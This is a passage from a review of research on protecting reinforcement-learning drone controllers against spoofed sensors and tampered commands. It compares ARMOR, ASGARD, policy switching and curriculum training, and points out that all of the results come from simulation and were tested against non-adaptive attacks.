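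A real drone doesn't have those details, so a "student" encoder learns to produce the same output from the last 200 estimates of the drone's state. Its training minimises

$$\|l_t - \bar l_t\|^2 + \|a(l_t) - a(\bar l_t)\|^2 + \mathcal L_{\text{attack}}$$

where $l_t$ is the student's output, $\bar l_t$ is the teacher's, and $a(\cdot)$ is the action that the policy takes in response. The last term penalises the student for misidentifying the type of attack. In flight, only the student and the policy would run.

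Dash and colleagues simulated attacks on five sensors, including GPS and the gyroscope. ARMOR completed 83–94% of missions, depending on the sensor, and never crashed. A policy trained adversarially, against a second policy that learns to disturb it, also never crashed and completed 78–92%. The difference was larger when a false GPS reading drifted gradually, with ARMOR completing 80.7% of missions and the adversarially trained policy 63.2%. ARMOR also needed about half as many training steps.

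The encoder's history probably helps because a gradual error becomes visible over time. A false GPS position may look plausible at any one moment but fail to match the drone's recorded speed. The history doesn't help against the umbrella attack, because ARMOR's input describes the drone's own position and motion, which stay correct while the tracker misjudges a person's distance.

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) switches a drone between five policies for avoiding moving obstacles. One policy was trained normally, and the other four were trained with an opponent that controlled 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of each action, respectively. The program records each policy's successes and failures, draws a random estimate of each policy's success rate from its record, and uses the policy with the highest estimate. It multiplies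 old results by 0.8 at every update so that recent ones count for more.

In simulation, switching produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training when the attacker altered the observations by projected gradient descent, but adversarial training gave more consistent results. A policy counts as successful here if the attack hardly changes its estimate of future reward. Measuring that change requires both the true observation and the false one. A simulator has both, but a drone under attack has only the false one, so it isn't clear how well switching would work outside a simulator.

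Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, instead train one policy against attacks that grow stronger in small steps. They monitor the temporal-difference error,

$$r + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted return from action $a$ in state $s$. The error is the gap between this prediction and what the next step suggests. At each stage, training keeps the distribution of these errors close to that of the stage before, so that the policy doesn't forget what it has learned. The extra training took about 2.35 hours on one desktop computer and adds no computation in flight.

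Detection by explanation looks for signs of an attack in how the policy uses its input, without changing the policy. For the simulated drone they had attacked, Hickling and colleagues calculated how much each part of the input contributed to the policy's action, then trained a second network to recognise the contributions typical of an attack. One version of this detector was right 80% of the time, and a faster one that used a sequence of observations was right 91% of the time. The method can also show an operator which part of the input caused an alarm. But a detector that was wrong for 9% of images during normal flight and checked 20 images per second would raise almost two false alarms every second, so the drone would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

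### Guarding the commands

None of these policies can help if an attacker changes a command after the policy has issued it. ASGARD, the 2026 defence by Salehi and Pattabiraman, adds a small monitor network between the policy and the motors. The monitor receives the student encoder's output, the command as it arrives, and a prediction of where the drone should be next. It calculates which command the policy originally issued and sends that on, so the drone can keep flying under attack instead of hovering or landing.

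When an attack changed one of the four commands, simulated drones with ASGARD completed 95% of missions on average without crashing. Drones with ARMOR completed about 50%. When all four commands were false, drones with ASGARD completed 67% of missions and those with ARMOR completed none.

The comparison favours ASGARD because ARMOR cannot correct a command. Replacing the monitor with a second copy of the policy would have been a more informative control. The policy chooses its command from the encoder's output, which the monitor also receives, so the monitor could in principle recompute the command and ignore the false one. ASGARD also works only if the attacker changes the command before it reaches the monitor. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the monitor is in read-only memory, but its output must still reach the motors, and an attacker who changes that output bypasses the defence.

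### New attacks

A common objection to all such defences is that they work only against the attacks their designers had in mind, and some of the evidence strongly supports this. In Dash and colleagues' study, the adversarially trained policy did well against the kind of attack it had been trained on, but completed only 0–5% of missions when the attack targeted a different sensor. In Panda and colleagues' study, a policy with no hardening performed better under false satellite positions than several hardened ones did.

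The newer defences did much better in their designers' tests:

| Defence | Attack during training | New attack | Missions completed | Best hardened alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | False GPS position | False gyroscope readings | 60% | 0% |
| ARMOR | False gyroscope readings | False GPS position | 70% | 5% |
| ASGARD | False pitch command | The other three commands, one at a time | 77% | 49% |
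| ASGARD | False gain command | The other three commands, one at a time | 74% | 31% |
| Curriculum training | Small computed changes to observations | Constant error in satellite position | 99–100% | 20–24% |

Under a new attack, policy switching also earned higher rewards than the competing methods, but the attack was very weak. It shifted the drone's reported position by about 0.05 units on a route roughly 13 units long.

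The figures for curriculum training need qualifying. A mission counted as complete if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it came too close to an obstacle. Panda and colleagues also chose the final policy from three versions by how well each avoided obstacles, and they report that comparison under a spoofing attack. The attack in the main test may therefore have influenced the choice of policy, even though it was not used in training.

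All the results in the table come from simulators. Hickling and colleagues' detector and the policy-switching method also ran only in simulation, and the tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES used recorded video. None of these experiments tried a defence on a flying drone.

The table also leaves out the most demanding kind of new attack, in which the attacker studies the finished defence and designs around it. The tests of ARMOR and ASGARD used errors of preset types and sizes that were not adapted to the defence. PercepGuard almost stopped raising alarms once the attacker took it into account, so a good result against an unfamiliar attack is weak evidence that a defence will work against an attacker who knows the drone is using it.
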